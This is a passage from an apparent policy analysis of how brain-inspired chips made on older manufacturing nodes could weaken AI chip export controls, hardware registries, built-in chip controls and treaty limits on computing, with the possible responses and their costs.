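Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a secret fab would be larger and easier to spot than a secret data centre. A 28-nm fab, however, would not need to be secret, because it openly makes chips for cars and appliances. Inspectors could find it easily, but they would have to find out which of its wafers held AI chips.

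Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 4.3 million SpiNNaker2 chips, or 6,200 wafers. One large fab could make them in less than five days at full capacity, or in a year using 1.3% of its capacity.

Sastry and colleagues suggest two ways to catch unrecorded production: putting sensors on manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Either would reveal extra wafers, but not whether a declared wafer held a different design from the one reported. To check the design, inspectors would need to examine masks or finished chips, which would expose the trade secrets of a fab's many customers. RRAM would be especially confusing because the same process steps can add program storage to a car's microcontroller or weight storage to an AI chip.

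Small, slow chips would also make a registry and built-in controls more expensive. About 430 SpiNNaker2 chips are needed to match one H100, so the registry would need about 430 entries instead of one. Aarne and Petrie hope their security hardware will cost little compared with the AI chip it protects, and think even a 10% cost increase would be acceptable. Giving every cheap mature-node chip its own enclosure would probably increase costs by far more than 10%. Manufacturers could protect a whole circuit board instead, but would then have to secure a larger enclosure with more connections.

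### What leverage would remain

A successful mature-node chip would greatly weaken controls on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Materials offer little leverage, and scanners would remain a chokepoint at 22 and 28 nm but much less of one at 65 nm and above.

Chip design software is a partial chokepoint. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany sell most of it, and the US government halted their sales to China for several weeks in 2025. But Chinese alternatives are more capable at 28 nm than at the leading edge, and engineers can keep using software they already have.

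Data centres could become the most important place to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s with their supporting equipment. In the analysis behind this figure, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At a tenth of that size, a site's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

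Slow chips wouldn't help anyone hide a data centre. The SpiNNaker2 chips needed to match 10,000 H100s would draw about 9.4 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s, and would take up far more space.

However, on the optimistic assumption that the 65-nm memristor chip from SK hynix and TetraMem could sustain its best measured efficiency across a whole system, the same amount of computing would take less than one megawatt. A breakthrough in energy efficiency would therefore do more to hide AI data centres than a breakthrough in manufacturing on old nodes.

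### Possible responses and their costs

Governments could judge chips by performance alone, regardless of node. The 4,800 TPP limit in US rules already works this way, but TPP can understate what a spiking chip achieves. Kashif and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to publish how much energy their chips use per result on a standard test. To recognise a handwritten digit, Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules and GPUs use 10 to 30 millijoules, which makes Loihi 2 at least 4,000 times more energy-efficient at this task. However, this test doesn't show whether a chip can run a large language model.

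Energy per result is therefore useful to buyers but a poor basis for export controls. A more relevant test would measure how fast a system of linked chips runs a standard large model. Regulators would have to pay for laboratory tests of each design, replace the model when it became outdated, and watch for manufacturers that tuned their chips to the test. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls at least once a year in any case.

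Governments could also regulate what buyers do with chips. They could require a licence to supply any chip for training or running large models, and leave other uses unrestricted. The United States moved towards this in November 2026 when it restricted China's remote access to advanced chips (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

Such rules are harder to apply to cheap chips that pass through several distributors. A company that makes hearing aids or heart monitors might have to prove that it wasn't building a data centre. The paperwork would be hardest on small manufacturers, which have fewer staff to handle it. The rules would also have little effect on a chip that never left the country where it was made.

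Wider controls on manufacturing tools would reach those domestic chips but would do the most harm. The same machines make chips for brakes, washing machines and ventilators. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles in 2021 because of a chip shortage that mainly affected mature nodes. China has about 30% of the world's wafer capacity, so cutting its production could cause similar shortages well beyond China. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, and they advise governments not to control other chips.

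The threat from brain-inspired chips doesn't yet justify that cost. A government might still restrict immersion scanners because they help SMIC make conventional AI processors, but it should weigh that case separately.

For now, the cheapest response is to watch for signs that the threat is growing:

- A foundry offers RRAM with eight or more levels per cell and publishes figures for yield and data retention.
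- A customer with no obvious use in cars, phones or appliances orders thousands of wafers of one large design.
- A team runs a model with many billions of weights on mature-node chips and measures the speed and energy use of the whole system.
- A cloud company offers the chips to paying customers.

Watching takes little beyond analysts' time, but it can produce false alarms. Ordinary one-bit RRAM, for example, is already common, so analysts can infer very little from it. Western foundries may refuse to discuss their customers, and Chinese ones have no reason to cooperate, so analysts would often have to buy finished products and take them apart, as they did to study SMIC's N+3 process.

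The main risk is that a government notices too late. TetraMem's slow progress suggests it would have time to react. A well-funded state programme could move faster, but it would still have to improve yields, write software and build data centres.

### Do controls push rivals towards other hardware?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that each new control gives rival countries another reason to build their own computing industry. Controls built into chips would add to that incentive. Ball considers a rival industry inevitable and expects American controls to stop working as a tool of foreign policy once it exists, but accepts that the controls on China have worked reasonably well so far.

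Ansari cites a mathematical model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues that partly supports this view. In the model, very strict controls can speed up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. The best policy is between these extremes and keeps compliance costs manageable for companies.

There is little sign that controls have pushed China towards brain-inspired chips. Most of the visible effort has gone into conventional processors from Huawei and SMIC. The team behind Darwin3 first tested it in December 2022, two months after the first of the current US chip controls, so most of the design work must have come before the controls. Intel and TetraMem, which could choose their process, moved to finer nodes. China's incentives could change if it could no longer get its scanners serviced.

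Supporters of built-in controls argue that they could reduce the pressure on rivals. If a chip could reliably enforce limits on its own use, a government might sell it to a buyer it would otherwise refuse. For example, Sastry and colleagues describe chips that communicate quickly only with a small approved group of other chips. A customer could use them for many purposes but couldn't combine thousands of them to train a very large model.

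Ball replies that a monitoring processor amounts to a security weakness that the government forces on every buyer, and possibly a means of surveillance. A foreign customer might accept a slower chip that doesn't have one. That would help makers of any uncontrolled hardware, including brain-inspired chips from older fabs.

Timing makes this dispute harder to settle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, chips with these controls would be widespread by about 2032 to 2034. If rivals have good alternatives by then, the controls will affect only customers who still buy American designs.

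### Denying a rival chips and sharing a limit

Brain-inspired chips would create different gaps in export controls, which aim to keep a rival behind, than in a treaty between rivals to limit AI.

A policy of denial depends on how much computing power each country has relative to the other. If the United States has millions of advanced processors, a few thousand mature-node chips in China make no difference to the balance. Such chips would matter only if China could make enough of them to add substantially to its computing power, which would take hundreds of thousands of wafers with today's designs.

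A treaty limit is a fixed amount of computing, so a much smaller system could exceed it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any site with more computing power than 16 H100s. About 6,900 SpiNNaker2 chips, which fit on ten wafers, match the peak speed of 16 H100s. The Technical University of Dresden's 35,000-chip machine matches about 81 H100s, so it would already need monitoring.

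Running continuously at its peak, that machine would perform 10²⁴ 8-bit operations in 72 days. In practice, its memory and software would keep it below that rate, and nobody has shown that SpiNNaker2 can train a large model. But a treaty's limits could still apply to hardware that is too slow to matter to a policy of denial.

Progress in software would widen this gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The H100 is about 54 times as fast as SpiNNaker2 per square millimetre, a difference that software progress at that rate would offset in a little over three and a half years. A rival with H100s would benefit from the same progress, so a country with only mature-node chips would stay just as far behind. A treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's reach would need lower limits every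 year and monitoring of smaller and smaller sites.

A treaty also has advantages over export controls. Its members can agree to open their fabs to one another, whereas under export controls China has no reason to admit inspectors who want to slow it down. Treaty members could also require owners to register large brain-inspired machines, which would be easy now because few exist and their makers publicise them.

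The treaty would need more members, however, if mature-node chips could do the same work as advanced processors. Aarne and Petrie note that a country able to make its own chips could leave out the agreed safeguards. Few countries can make advanced processors, but many more have older fabs. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring most countries into the treaty, and propose export controls and sanctions against those that refuse.

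The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify. A government could argue that this includes research on efficient AI chips that any fab could make. But work on memristors also improves the memory in car controllers and medical sensors, and Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to do little harm outside AI. Members would have to decide whether to stop such research before anyone knew whether it would produce a competitive AI chip.
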